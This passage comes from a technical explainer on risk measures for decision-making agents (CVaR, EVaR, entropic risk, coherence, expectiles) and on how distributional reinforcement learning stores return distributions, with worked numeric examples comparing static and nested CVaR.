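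At a level of 0.05, the opponent can make each outcome up to 20 times more likely. Raising the disaster's probability from 0.001 to 0.02 changes the mean to 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−1000) = −10.2. An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.05 therefore values the risky action exactly as a risk-neutral agent would if the disaster were 20 times more likely. The crossover is at 0.202 because a risk-neutral agent is indifferent when the chance of disaster is one in 202, which equals 0.001 divided by 0.202.

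Even a designer who accepts the whole case for expected utility has a reason to use CVaR if they suspect that the estimated chance of disaster is too low. The reweighting form shows that maximising CVaR at 0.05 guards against underestimates of up to a factor of 20. This protection is crude, because an outcome with an estimated probability of 0 stays at 0 at any level, and the reweighting can also change probabilities that are known exactly. Faced with a fair coin toss for 10 or 0, an agent that maximises CVaR at 0.05 plans as though it were certain to get 0.

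### Exponential measures and the worst case

The entropic risk measure uses an exponential function to give bad outcomes more weight:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\beta Z}\bigr]$$

The coefficient β is a positive number that sets how cautious the agent is. The score is the certain payment that an agent with an exponential utility function would find as good as the gamble. Ranking gambles by this score is the same as ranking them by expected utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom, which CVaR does not. Engineers also like it because a planner can compute it one step at a time, much like an ordinary mean.

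The risky action scores about 8.26 with a coefficient β of 0.001 and about −313 with a β of 0.01. The score weights the disaster $e^{1010\beta}$ times as heavily as an ordinary result, or about 2.7 times at the lower coefficient and more than 24,000 times at the higher one. The agent switches to the safe action when β passes about 0.0026. When β is small, the score is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Unlike a variance penalty, however, it doesn't penalize windfalls, since a higher return always raises the score.

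The right coefficient also depends on the unit of reward. If a designer switches the rewards from dollars to cents, they must divide β by 100 to keep the agent's choices the same. A level of 0.05 would not need to change.

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces the coefficient with a level between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \sup_{\beta > 0}\Bigl\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Bigr\}$$

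The formula tries every coefficient, charges a penalty that is larger for small ones, and keeps the best result. EVaR has a reweighting form too. The opponent's limit is now on relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$\sum_i \xi_i \log\frac{\xi_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

This limit applies to the probabilities as a whole, so the opponent can multiply the probability of one rare outcome by a very large factor. At a level of 0.05, the opponent can raise the chance of disaster from 0.001 to about 0.534, which gives the risky action a score of about −529. EVaR is never higher than CVaR or VaR at the same level, and here it is much lower. It favours the safe action at every level below about 0.996, whereas CVaR does so only below 0.202. A designer who replaces CVaR with EVaR but keeps the level at 0.05 therefore gets a much more cautious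 agent.

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced EVaR partly to make computation easier. EVaR is calculated from the average of the total's exponential. When the total is a sum of many independent parts, that average is the product of the parts' average exponentials. CVaR can't be calculated part by part in this way and may require the distribution of the whole sum.

The worst case is simply the lowest return that has any chance of occurring:

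$$\mathrm{WC}(Z) = \min\{x_i : p_i > 0\}$$

Under the worst-case measure, the risky action scores −1000, even if the disaster happens only once in a trillion attempts. CVaR and EVaR approach this score as α goes to 0, and entropic risk approaches it as β grows without limit. The worst-case measure suits a designer who can list what might go wrong but has no idea how likely each outcome is. In most real settings, an unlimited list includes a terrible outcome for every action, and the measure then cannot distinguish between the actions.

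### Coherence

By the late 1990s, finance had several competing measures and no agreed test of a good one. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. If $\psi$ is the score and higher is better, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity:** if X returns at least as much as Y in every case, then $\psi(X) \ge \psi(Y)$.
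- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain amount $c$ to every return adds $c$ to the score.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- **Subadditivity:** combining two positions creates no extra risk. For losses, the risk of the sum is at most the sum of the risks. For rewards, the inequality turns around, and $\psi(X + Y) \ge \psi(X) + \psi(Y)$.

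VaR has the first three properties but lacks subadditivity. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, illustrate the failure with bonds from two rival companies, Nokia and Motorola, assuming that at most one defaults. Suppose each bond earns 10, except that with probability 0.04 its issuer defaults and it loses 100. At a level of 0.05, each bond alone has a VaR of 10, because the probability of default is below 0.05. An investor who holds both has a 0.08 chance that one defaults, which gives a total of −90. Since 0.08 is above 0.05, the pair has a VaR of −90, although the separate VaRs add up to 20.

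Two bonds from the same company would have a VaR of 20, so an investor who maximises VaR puts everything into one company. CVaR is −78 for each bond alone, −90 for the mixed pair and −156 for two bonds from one company, so of the two pairs, an investor who maximises CVaR prefers the mixed one.

A list of equally likely scenarios shows why CVaR passes the test. In the 50 scenarios with the lowest combined total, neither part can have a lower average than in its own worst 50. Acerbi and Tasche used this argument for samples, then extended it to distributions. They rejected measures that fail, writing that discussing non-coherent measures of risk was "as useless and dangerous as speaking of non-coherent measures of temperature".

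That verdict is too broad for planning. Subadditivity matters when someone adds up risks, as a regulator does across the branches of a bank or an operator might across a fleet of delivery robots. Even if each robot meets its own VaR limit, the fleet as a whole may be far outside it. Together with homogeneity, subadditivity also makes portfolio problems easier to optimise, because a search can't get stuck at local optima that fall short of the best solution. A single agent that ranks a short list of actions doesn't add up risks. For that agent, the most serious failure is a violation of monotonicity, which led the variance-based agent to refuse a sure improvement.

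Entropic risk is neither homogeneous nor subadditive. With a coefficient of 0.001, the risky action scores 8.26, but doubling all its returns gives a score of 13.5 rather than the 16.5 that homogeneity would require. Whether this is a defect depends on the application. A company that could survive a loss of 1000 but not one of 2000 has good reason to fear the doubled gamble more than twice as much.

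The table collects the scores for the risky action. It also gives the setting at which the agent switches to the safe payment.

| Measure | Setting | Score of the risky action | Agent takes the safe 5 if | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 8.99 | never | yes |
| Variance (lower is better) | none | 1019 | always | no |
| Mean minus a multiple of variance | 0.004 | 4.91 | multiple is above 0.0039 | no |
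| VaR | α = 0.05 | 10 | α is 0.001 or less | no |
| CVaR | α = 0.25 | 5.96 | α is below 0.202 | yes |
| CVaR | α = 0.05 | −10.2 | α is below 0.202 | yes |
| Mean mixed with CVaR at 0.05 (spectral) | half each | −0.61 | CVaR's share is above 0.21 | yes |
| Distortion with $r(p) = p^k$ | k = 2 | 7.98 | k is above 4.96 | yes, if k is at least 1 |
| Entropic risk | β = 0.001 | 8.26 | β is above 0.0026 | no |
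| Entropic risk | β = 0.01 | −313 | β is above 0.0026 | no |
| EVaR | α = 0.25 | −280 | α is below 0.996 | yes |
| EVaR | α = 0.05 | −529 | α is below 0.996 | yes |
| Worst case | none | −1000 | always | yes |

Coherence rules out some measures but leaves a range from 8.99 to −1000, so it can't settle the choice by itself.

### What the banks' regulators chose

The most prominent adopter of CVaR is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Its earlier rules for trading losses relied mainly on VaR models. *The market risk framework* (2019), published by the Committee, says the 2008 financial crisis exposed how poorly those rules measured the risk of extreme losses. In 2016, the Committee issued a revised standard that replaced VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR.

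The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank that uses its own model to calculate expected shortfall every day over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. At that level, the risky action would score −30.4. Because regulators evidently did not trust a tail average drawn from calm years, the bank must also calibrate the figure to the 12 months in which its current portfolio would have done worst, using a record that goes back at least to 2007.

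For risks with too little data to model, the bank uses a stress scenario instead. If the supervisor finds none of its scenarios acceptable, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. The rules therefore use CVaR where there is enough data to estimate a tail and the worst case where there isn't, and an agent's designer could reasonably do the same.

Regulators chose expected shortfall for banks that model their own risk, but many banks prefer to use a standardised formula, which the rules also allow. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules (known as FRTB), both chose the formula, Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. Risk managers expect softer rules to increase modelling only slightly, according to Wilkes (2026) in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*.

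### Choosing a measure and a level

CVaR's main drawback for an agent meant to seek high returns is that it ignores everything above the worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose an action returns 4 with probability 0.05 and a million otherwise. Its CVaR at 0.05 is 4, so the agent prefers a guaranteed 5. Adding the mean to the objective with any positive weight makes the million count, but a large enough gain can then outweigh a disaster, as it can under the mean alone.

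CVaR also gives little weight to events that are much rarer than its level. In the risky action's worst 5%, the disaster makes up only a fiftieth of the probability, and the rest consists of ordinary results of 10. If the disaster were a one-in-a-million event, CVaR at 0.05 would be 9.98, and the agent would take the risk. EVaR at the same level would still be about −251. Lowering α towards one in a million or switching to EVaR gives more protection against such events, but either change makes the agent extremely cautious about everything else.

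Every measure that has a setting is sensitive to it. Lowering CVaR's level α from 0.25 to 0.01 reduces the risky action's score from 5.96 to −91. Entropic risk is harder to tune, because raising β from 0.001 to 0.005 lowers the score from 8.26 to −18.8 and few people have an intuition for what β means. CVaR's level is easier to choose because the opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. A designer who thinks the estimated chance of a disaster could be five times too low can set α to 0.2, which gives the risky action a score of 4.95, just under the safe payment.

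CVaR is also easy to explain to an owner or a regulator as the average of the worst 5% of runs. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, counts ease of interpretation as an advantage of measures such as VaR and CVaR when applied to a plan's total return.

Estimating CVaR takes more data than estimating the mean. Acerbi and Tasche sort the sampled returns and average the lowest α fraction. With 1000 trials of the risky action and a level of 0.05, they would average the lowest 50. If exactly one trial ended in disaster, the estimate is −10.2, which is the true value. If two did, it is −30.4. If none did, which has a 37% chance of happening, it is 10. The mean varies less, since its estimates from the same three samples would be 8.99, 7.98 and 10.

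Estimation raises a more technical problem too. Delage describes a measure as elicitable if it is the single value that minimises some average prediction error. The mean is elicitable because it minimises squared error, and VaR because it minimises a lopsided absolute error. A neural network can learn such a measure directly by ordinary regression. Delage cites a result by Bellini and Bignozzi that the only coherent measures with this property are expectiles. The expectile with weight τ, for τ of at least 0.5, is the value $e$ that solves

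$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(e - Z)_+\bigr] = (1 - \tau)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z - e)_+\bigr]$$

An expectile balances shortfalls against surpluses, with each unit of shortfall counting τ/(1 − τ) times as much as a unit of surplus. With τ = 0.95, shortfalls count 19 times as much, and the risky action scores −8.85, close to its CVaR at 0.05. Expectiles are coherent and easy to learn, but it is hard to explain to an owner in plain words what a score of −8.85 means.

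CVaR is not an expectile, except at the extremes, where it equals the mean or the worst case, so a network can't learn it alone by minimising a single error of this kind. This is much less of a problem for an agent that stores return distributions. Once the agent has learned a set of quantiles, each of which is elicitable, it can average the lowest ones to get CVaR, or weight them differently to get any other spectral measure. The owner can then change the measure used to score a known policy without retraining the agent.

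## How does an agent compute a distribution over future returns?

Every risk measure is calculated from a return distribution. Bellman's equation lets an agent compute the average return without listing every possible future. The same method works for whole distributions, although they are much harder to store than averages.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $Z(s,a)$ be the random return when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues relate it to the next step's return by

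$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(S',A')$$

where $R$ is the reward, $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action, and the $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. The distributional Bellman operator is the update that applies the right-hand side to whatever distributions the agent has stored. It multiplies each return from the next step by the discount factor, adds the reward, and mixes the results according to the probability of each next state and action.

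Suppose that an agent's first step earns 2. With probability 0.6, it then reaches a state where its policy takes the safe action, which pays 5. With probability 0.4, it reaches a state where its policy takes the risky action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the update gives:

| What happens next | Probability | Return from the next state | Return from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.6 | 5 | 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 |
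| Risky action goes well | 0.4 × 0.999 = 0.3996 | 10 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |
| Risky action ends in disaster | 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004 | −1000 | 2 − 0.9 × 1000 = −898 |

The mean of the new distribution is about 7.94, the same value the ordinary Bellman equation gives. But the disaster still has its own entry, with a lower probability and a discounted loss. Another update would carry that entry back one more step.

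The idea of studying the distribution of returns is almost as old as Bellman's equation. Stratton Jaquette published on it in 1973, and in 1982 Matthew Sobel showed how to calculate the variance of a discounted return step by step. Sobel and Kun-Jen Chung studied the full distribution functions in 1987, and D. J. White used distributional equations in operations research in 1988. Bellemare and colleagues write that, before their paper made the distribution the main thing to learn, reinforcement learning researchers had used it only for particular purposes, such as risk-aware behaviour.

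### Why repeated updates converge

If a task has a fixed number of steps, the agent can work backwards once from the last step. If the task has no last step, the agent guesses a return distribution for every state and applies the update repeatedly. Whether these guesses approach the true distributions depends on how the update changes the distance between distributions.

The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For distributions with cumulative functions $F$ and $G$, it equals the average gap between their quantiles:

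$$W_1(F,G) = \int_0^1 \bigl|F^{-1}(u) - G^{-1}(u)\bigr|\,du$$

The safe action's distribution becomes the risky one's if we move 0.999 of the probability from 5 to 10 and 0.001 from 5 to −1000. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 1005 = 6.

Updating two different sets of guesses under the same policy shrinks the largest distance between them, over all states and actions, to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. Adding the same reward to both doesn't change the distance between them, and discounting multiplies every gap by $\gamma$. Mixing can't increase the largest distance, because probability can move separately within each possible next state, and the average of the separate distances can't exceed the largest.

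Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. The true distributions don't change when the agent updates them, so any other guesses move closer to them with each update. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest error falls at least tenfold every 22 updates.

The proof depends on the choice of distance. Total variation, for example, compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to exactly the same values. A guaranteed return of 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 are therefore as far apart as two distributions can be, and they remain so after a discount factor of 0.9 changes the returns to 0 and 0.9. Bellemare and colleagues note that the update is not a contraction in total variation, Kullback–Leibler divergence or Kolmogorov distance.

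### When the agent also chooses its actions

The argument fails if the agent keeps changing its policy to take whichever action currently has the highest mean return. Bellemare and colleagues show this with a two-state example. The first state leads only to the second, where one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent should prefer the second action, because its mean reward is 0.01.

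Suppose the agent's guesses are all correct, except that it believes the gamble pays 0.99 or −1.01. This guess is 0.02 from the truth, but it gives the gamble a mean of −0.01, so the agent switches to the certain 0. Without discounting, the next update assigns the first state a certain return of 0. The true return there is 1.01 or −0.99, so the new guess is a distance of 1 from the true distribution. One update has increased the largest error from 0.02 to 1, even though the error in the mean has halved.

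In this example, another update corrects the error. But if the two actions have exactly the same mean, the return distribution may never converge, because a badly chosen tie-breaking rule can make the agent alternate between the certain 0 and the gamble at every update. The mean stays at 0, but CVaR at level 0.5 jumps between 0 and −1. Lhéritier and Bondoux (2022), in *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that the distributions do converge when only one policy is optimal.

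An owner who wants reliable figures for the worst outcomes can avoid the problem by fixing the policy before evaluating it. Choosing actions by a tail measure is harder. Ávila Pires and colleagues add stock to the state partly to widen the range of goals that such updates can optimise.

### Why the agent must compress distributions

Even with a fixed policy, exact distributions quickly become too large to store. Suppose a task pays 0 or 1 at random on every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. After 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ different possible returns, more than a million. Without discounting there would be only 21, because many reward sequences would have the same total. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* notes that the number of possible returns may grow exponentially with the number of steps, which makes approximation unavoidable. In an endless task, the distribution is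 in general infinite-dimensional (*Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so no fixed number of values can describe it exactly.

The agent therefore follows every update with a projection, which replaces the new distribution with a nearby one that fits in a fixed amount of memory. The replacement has a limited number of atoms, each a possible return paired with its probability. One method fixes the returns and adjusts their probabilities, and another fixes the probabilities and adjusts the returns. *Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these two as the dominant representations in practice.

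### Fixed returns, adjustable probabilities

The categorical method places its atoms on an evenly spaced grid. A designer chooses the lowest and highest returns and the number of atoms, and the agent stores a probability for each atom. An update usually moves the atoms off the grid, so the agent has to put their probability back on it. If a return $y$ lands between neighbouring grid points $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$, the agent divides its probability between them according to how close they are:

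$$\text{share of } z_i = \frac{z_{i+1}-y}{z_{i+1}-z_i}, \qquad \text{share of } z_{i+1} = \frac{y-z_i}{z_{i+1}-z_i}$$

Anything beyond either end of the grid goes to the atom at that end.

Take a grid of 52 atoms from −1000 to 20, spaced 20 apart, and apply it to the update in the first table. The return of 6.5 gives 67.5% of its probability to the atom at 0 and the rest to the atom at 20. The return of 11 gives them 45% and 55%. The disaster at −898 gives 90% of its probability to −900 and 10% to −880. The new distribution is:

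| Return | Probability |
|---|---|
| −900 | 0.00036 |
| −880 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | 0.58482 |
| 20 | 0.41478 |

The distribution on the grid still has a mean of about 7.94. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi et al., 2019) shows that the categorical method computes means exactly as long as the grid covers every return. However, the method spreads the distribution out, and it overestimated the variance in the paper's test on a chain of states. The extra spread also lowers CVaR. At a level of 0.05, the true CVaR from the starting state is about −0.74, but the distribution on the grid gives −7.18, because some of the probability of ordinary returns of 6.5 has moved to 0. A grid that covers the disaster therefore overstates the risk, and the error can be large if the spacing is wide.

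The more dangerous mistake is a grid that doesn't extend low enough. If the lowest atom is at −100, the agent records the risky action's disaster as a loss of 100. The disaster's probability is still right, but the action's mean return rises from 8.99 to 9.89 and its CVaR at 0.05 rises from −10.2 to 7.8. An agent that maximises CVaR at that level would then take the risky action instead of the certain 5. Probability accumulating on the lowest atom is a warning sign that the true losses may be worse.

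The projected update still converges because it is a contraction in the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative distribution functions by their squared differences. Each update multiplies the largest distance by at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* also proves convergence for a version that learns from samples. The limit only approximates the true distribution, but *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) notes that adding atoms can bring it as close as desired.

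The error guarantee is weak for rare events. Rowland and colleagues bound the average error in what are effectively smoothed cumulative probabilities at the grid points. With 51 atoms and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 0.09. Removing a disaster with a probability of 0.001 would change each of these probabilities by at most 0.001, so a computed distribution could omit the disaster and still satisfy the bound.

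### Fixed probabilities, adjustable returns

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the arrangement. Their quantile method gives each of $N$ atoms a probability of $1/N$ and adjusts the returns. Each atom stands for one slice of the distribution, and the best place for it is the median of that slice, because this minimises the average distance that probability must move. Atom $i$ therefore goes to the quantile at

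$$\hat\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2N}$$

With four atoms, these midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The update in the first table has quantiles of 6.5, 6.5, 11 and 11 at those points. The stored distribution therefore omits the disaster, and its mean is 8.75 instead of 7.94.

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can learn the quantiles from samples by quantile regression. When a sampled return is above the current estimate of the quantile at $\tau$, the agent raises the estimate by $\tau$ times a small step, and when the return is below it, the agent lowers it by $(1-\tau)$ times the same step. The estimate settles where a fraction $\tau$ of returns fall below it.

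With 200 atoms, the lowest midpoint is 0.0025. Suppose the agent samples the risky action 1000 times and sees one disaster. While its lowest estimate is between −1000 and 10, the 999 good results raise it by about 2.5 steps and the disaster lowers it by about 1. The estimate therefore climbs to 10, and the stored distribution no longer includes the disaster. A loss of a million would lower the estimate by the same amount as a loss of 1000.

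In general, a worst outcome with probability $p$ appears in the stored distribution only if the agent has at least $1/(2p)$ atoms. The risky action's disaster needs 500 atoms, and a one-in-a-million disaster would need 500,000. With exactly 500, the lowest midpoint equals the probability of the disaster, so the lowest quantile is −1000 by the usual definition, although quantile regression could settle anywhere between −1000 and 10. If the lowest atom is at −1000, the stored distribution gives the disaster a probability of 0.002, twice its true value.

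The table shows what each representation does to the risky action, whose CVaR the agent compares with the certain payment of 5.

| Representation | Stored disaster | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 | Action with the higher CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distribution | −1000, probability 0.001 | 8.99 | −10.2 | safe |
| Categorical, −1000 to 20, 52 atoms | −1000, probability 0.001 | 8.99 | −20 | safe |
| Categorical, −100 to 20, 13 atoms | −100, probability 0.001 | 9.89 | 7.8 | risky |
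| Quantile, 200 atoms | none | 10 | 10 | risky |
| Quantile, 500 atoms | −1000, probability 0.002 | 7.98 | −30.4 | safe |
| Quantile, 1000 atoms | −1000, probability 0.001 | 8.99 | −10.2 | safe |

The last row retains the disaster, but the projection removes it one step further back. The starting state in the first table reaches the risky action with probability 0.4, so the disaster's probability there is 0.0004, which is below the lowest midpoint of 0.0005 for 1000 atoms. Adding atoms doesn't prevent this loss in general. If a single atom represents the disaster in one state's distribution, and the agent reaches that state with probability below one half, the projection drops the disaster from the previous state's distribution unless other bad outcomes fill the same slice.

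Errors like this can affect a risk-neutral agent too. Rowland and colleagues constructed a choice between two paths. One has an average return of 1 and a long tail of high returns, and the other has an average return of 0.85 and a long tail of losses. The quantile method missed both tails, so the agent chose the worse path. The same thing happened with the categorical method when its grid covered only returns from 0 to 2.

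The quantile method is useful when the range of returns isn't known in advance, because it needs no grid and its atoms can move to wherever the returns are in each state. Dabney and colleagues proved that the projected update is a contraction when distance is measured as the largest gap between corresponding quantiles. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) states that, under its assumptions, the approximation error by that measure vanishes as the number of quantiles grows. Those assumptions must exclude distributions like the risky action's, because unless the stored probability of the disaster is exactly right, some quantile is wrong by 1010, the full difference between −1000 and 10, however many atoms there are.

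A designer who knows roughly how rare the disaster is can give the atoms unequal probabilities. Lhéritier and Bondoux prove that the midpoint rule remains optimal in this case. Two atoms with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 would represent the risky action's return distribution exactly. With more atoms, giving the lowest few very small probabilities would preserve more of the rare losses than giving all atoms equal probabilities.

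### Neural-network versions

When there are too many states to store separately, a neural network takes the state as input and produces the atoms for each action. C51's 51 possible returns lie on a grid from −10 to 10. After each observed step, C51 projects the updated distribution onto this grid and trains the network to predict the result. The risky action's disaster would therefore count as −10. Bellemare and colleagues chose the range after preliminary experiments on five Atari games. In those games, too few atoms could lead to poor play, and adding more always improved the scores.

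Dabney and colleagues' network, QR-DQN, produces quantiles instead, usually 200. Its median score on the Atari games was 33% higher than C51's. However, the games reward a high average score, so this result is weak evidence of how well either network represents rare losses. The basic QR-DQN design doesn't keep the quantiles in order, so its estimate for the 0.3 quantile may be higher than its estimate for the 0.4 quantile. Lhéritier and Bondoux cite work in which networks that enforce the order gave better results.

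Later designs remove the fixed list of quantile levels. Implicit quantile networks take the level as an input, so a user can query the quantile at 0.0005 directly. Training still uses sampled levels, and if these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one in a thousand falls in the range that contains the disaster. Fully parameterised networks learn both the levels and the returns at those levels. *Value Flows* (2025) instead applies the distributional Bellman update to probability densities, which describe continuous distributions without atoms.

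### How errors build up over a long plan

The agent makes a projection error at every step, and these errors can accumulate. *Beyond Average Return* gives a bound for the quantile method in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. If a task has $H$ steps, each reward lies in a range of width $\Delta_R$ and the agent stores $N$ atoms, then for every state and action

$$W_1(\text{stored}, \text{true}) \le \frac{H^2 \Delta_R}{2N}$$

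One factor of $H$ comes from the number of projections, and the other from the range of the total return, which may widen with every step. Doubling the length of the plan therefore requires four times as many atoms for the same guarantee. For CVaR at level alpha, the possible error is 1/alpha times larger, or 20 times larger when alpha is 0.05.

The paper tests the bound on a chain of 70 steps, each of which pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Without discounting, the exact distribution has at most 71 possible returns, so it is easy to calculate for comparison. With 1000 atoms, the bound on the distance was about twice the true error. The errors in CVaR at levels of 0.1 and 0.25 grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted, but the bound on them was several times their actual size.

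The bound is much less useful for the risky action, which, unlike this chain, includes a rare disaster. With 200 atoms and a single step, the bound allows a distance of 1010/400, or about 2.5. Erasing the disaster completely creates a distance of only 0.001 × 1010 = 1.01, well within the bound, but raises CVaR at 0.05 by 20.2, from −10.2 to 10. To guarantee that CVaR is correct to within 1 over a ten-step plan with the same range of rewards, the agent would need 1,010,000 atoms. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that a few hundred atoms will preserve a rare loss.

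### What an agent can pass back exactly

An agent can calculate some summaries of a distribution without a projection. For example, it can calculate the mean with Bellman's equation. Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if an agent can always calculate those statistics for a state from the rewards, the probabilities and the same statistics for the next states.

The mean and variance together are Bellman closed, but variance alone is not, because when an agent may reach either of two states, the spread of its return also depends on how far apart the mean returns from those states are. More generally, the moments of the return (the averages of $Z$, $Z^2$ and so on) up to any power form a closed set. Rowland and colleagues proved that, with discounting, such sets of moments are essentially the only finite closed sets in which every statistic is the average of some function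 of the return. Without discounting, exponential utilities also qualify, which is why a planner can calculate entropic risk one step at a time.

*Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can't compute its median return from the medians stored for the states it may reach next. One state returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, so its median is 1. Another returns 0 with probability 0.6 and some number $k$ between 0 and 1 otherwise, so its median is 0. If the agent reaches each state half the time, its return is 0 with probability 0.4, $k$ with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.4. The median of this return is $k$, but the stored medians are 1 and 0 whatever the value of $k$.

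*Beyond Average Return* states that neither quantiles nor CVaR are known to belong to any finite closed set. Cho and colleagues have since proved that quantiles do not belong to one. CVaR is difficult because computing it for one state may require CVaR at a different level for a later state. Suppose that an agent moves from one state to a second with probability 0.1 and otherwise receives a much better return. The worst 5% of outcomes from the first state are then the worst half of the outcomes from the second, so the first state's CVaR at level 0.05 depends on the second state's CVaR at level 0.5. With other probabilities, it would depend on other levels.

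The lowest possible return is easier to compute. Cho and colleagues show that it is Bellman closed, since the agent only has to discount the lowest return from each possible next state, add the reward and keep the smallest result. From the starting state in the first table, this gives exactly −898. An agent can also compute the probability of a disaster exactly, as the expected value of a separate undiscounted reward that is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 otherwise. If the agent's owner can say in advance which event they fear, storing these two numbers for each action preserves information that 200 quantiles would lose. Computing them requires a model of the world, however, because an agent that learns only from samples can't identify the lowest possible return until it appears in a sample.

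## Should risk be judged once for the whole plan or again at every step?

An agent that plans step by step needs a definition of "the worst 5%", because the CVaR of one state can depend on the CVaR of a later state at a different level. It could mean the worst 5% of complete runs, as seen from the start, or the worst 5% of the outcomes still possible, reassessed at each step. The two definitions are identical for a single choice but can lead to opposite decisions over many steps.

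Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, compare three ways to apply CVaR to a plan. Static CVaR, which they call precommitted, measures risk once, on the total return from the start:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\bigr)$$

Nested CVaR works backwards from the last step. It replaces the uncertain result of that step with its CVaR, adds this number to the reward from the step before, takes the CVaR of the sum, and continues to the start. If $V(s)$ is the nested value of state $s$ under a fixed policy, then

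$$V(s) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(R + \gamma V(S')\bigr)$$

which is Bellman's equation with CVaR in place of the mean.

Like static CVaR, fixed CVaR uses the full distribution of the remaining return, but at every step the agent ignores what has happened so far and picks the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR at the same alpha. All three versions equal the mean when alpha is 1 and approach the worst case as alpha goes to 0.

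### Plans that the agent abandons

A planning method is time consistent if the agent later makes the choices it planned to make. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show how fixed CVaR fails this test. An agent using this measure at a level of 0.1 considers an action that returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

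Viewed from the start, the outcomes that follow the second choice are exactly the worst 10%, so the plan's CVaR is the mean of the option the agent plans to take there. That mean is 0.7 for the gamble and 0 for the certain 0, so the agent plans to gamble. If it does reach the second choice, the gamble on its own has a CVaR of −2, so an agent that uses fixed CVaR takes the certain 0 instead.

An agent that uses static CVaR keeps to its plan by changing the CVaR level at later choices. At the second choice it uses a level of 1 instead of 0.1, because every outcome still possible there belongs to the original worst 10%. Gagne and Dayan call static CVaR time consistent for this reason. Other researchers call it inconsistent, because an agent that measured its risk again at the second choice, using the original level, would want to change its plan. They disagree about what counts as time consistency,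 not about how the agent behaves.

Under nested CVaR, the agent doesn't need to commit to a plan in advance, because the gamble is worth −2 from the outset and the agent both plans to take the 0 and later does so. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply static measures repeatedly in this way. In this example, the stable plan is worse by static CVaR, scoring 0 when 0.7 was available.

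### Bad luck once, or at every step

Nested CVaR has a reputation for extreme caution, but it isn't always the harsher measure. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent receives a single reward of 1 if it survives to the end, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the run early. At a level of 0.1, that 5% takes up half of the worst tenth, so the nested value halves with every step. The nested agent behaves like a risk-neutral one with a discount factor of

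$$\gamma' = 1 - \frac{1-\gamma}{\alpha}$$

where $1-\gamma$ is the chance of termination per step and alpha is larger than that chance. With 0.05 and 0.1, $\gamma'$ is 0.5.

After two steps the nested value is therefore 0.25, and the mean is 0.95², or about 0.90. The run fails with probability 0.0975, so failures make up all but 0.0025 of the worst 0.1 of probability. Static CVaR is therefore 0.0025/0.1 = 0.025, much lower than either the nested value or the mean.

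The order is reversed in another example, where each step gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The table gives the values of both examples for plans of up to four steps, with no discounting beyond the chance of termination. The level is 0.1 for the survival reward and 0.15 for the gains and losses.

| Steps | Survival reward, static | Survival reward, nested | Gains and losses, static | Gains and losses, nested |
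|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.61 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1.25 | −1.33 |

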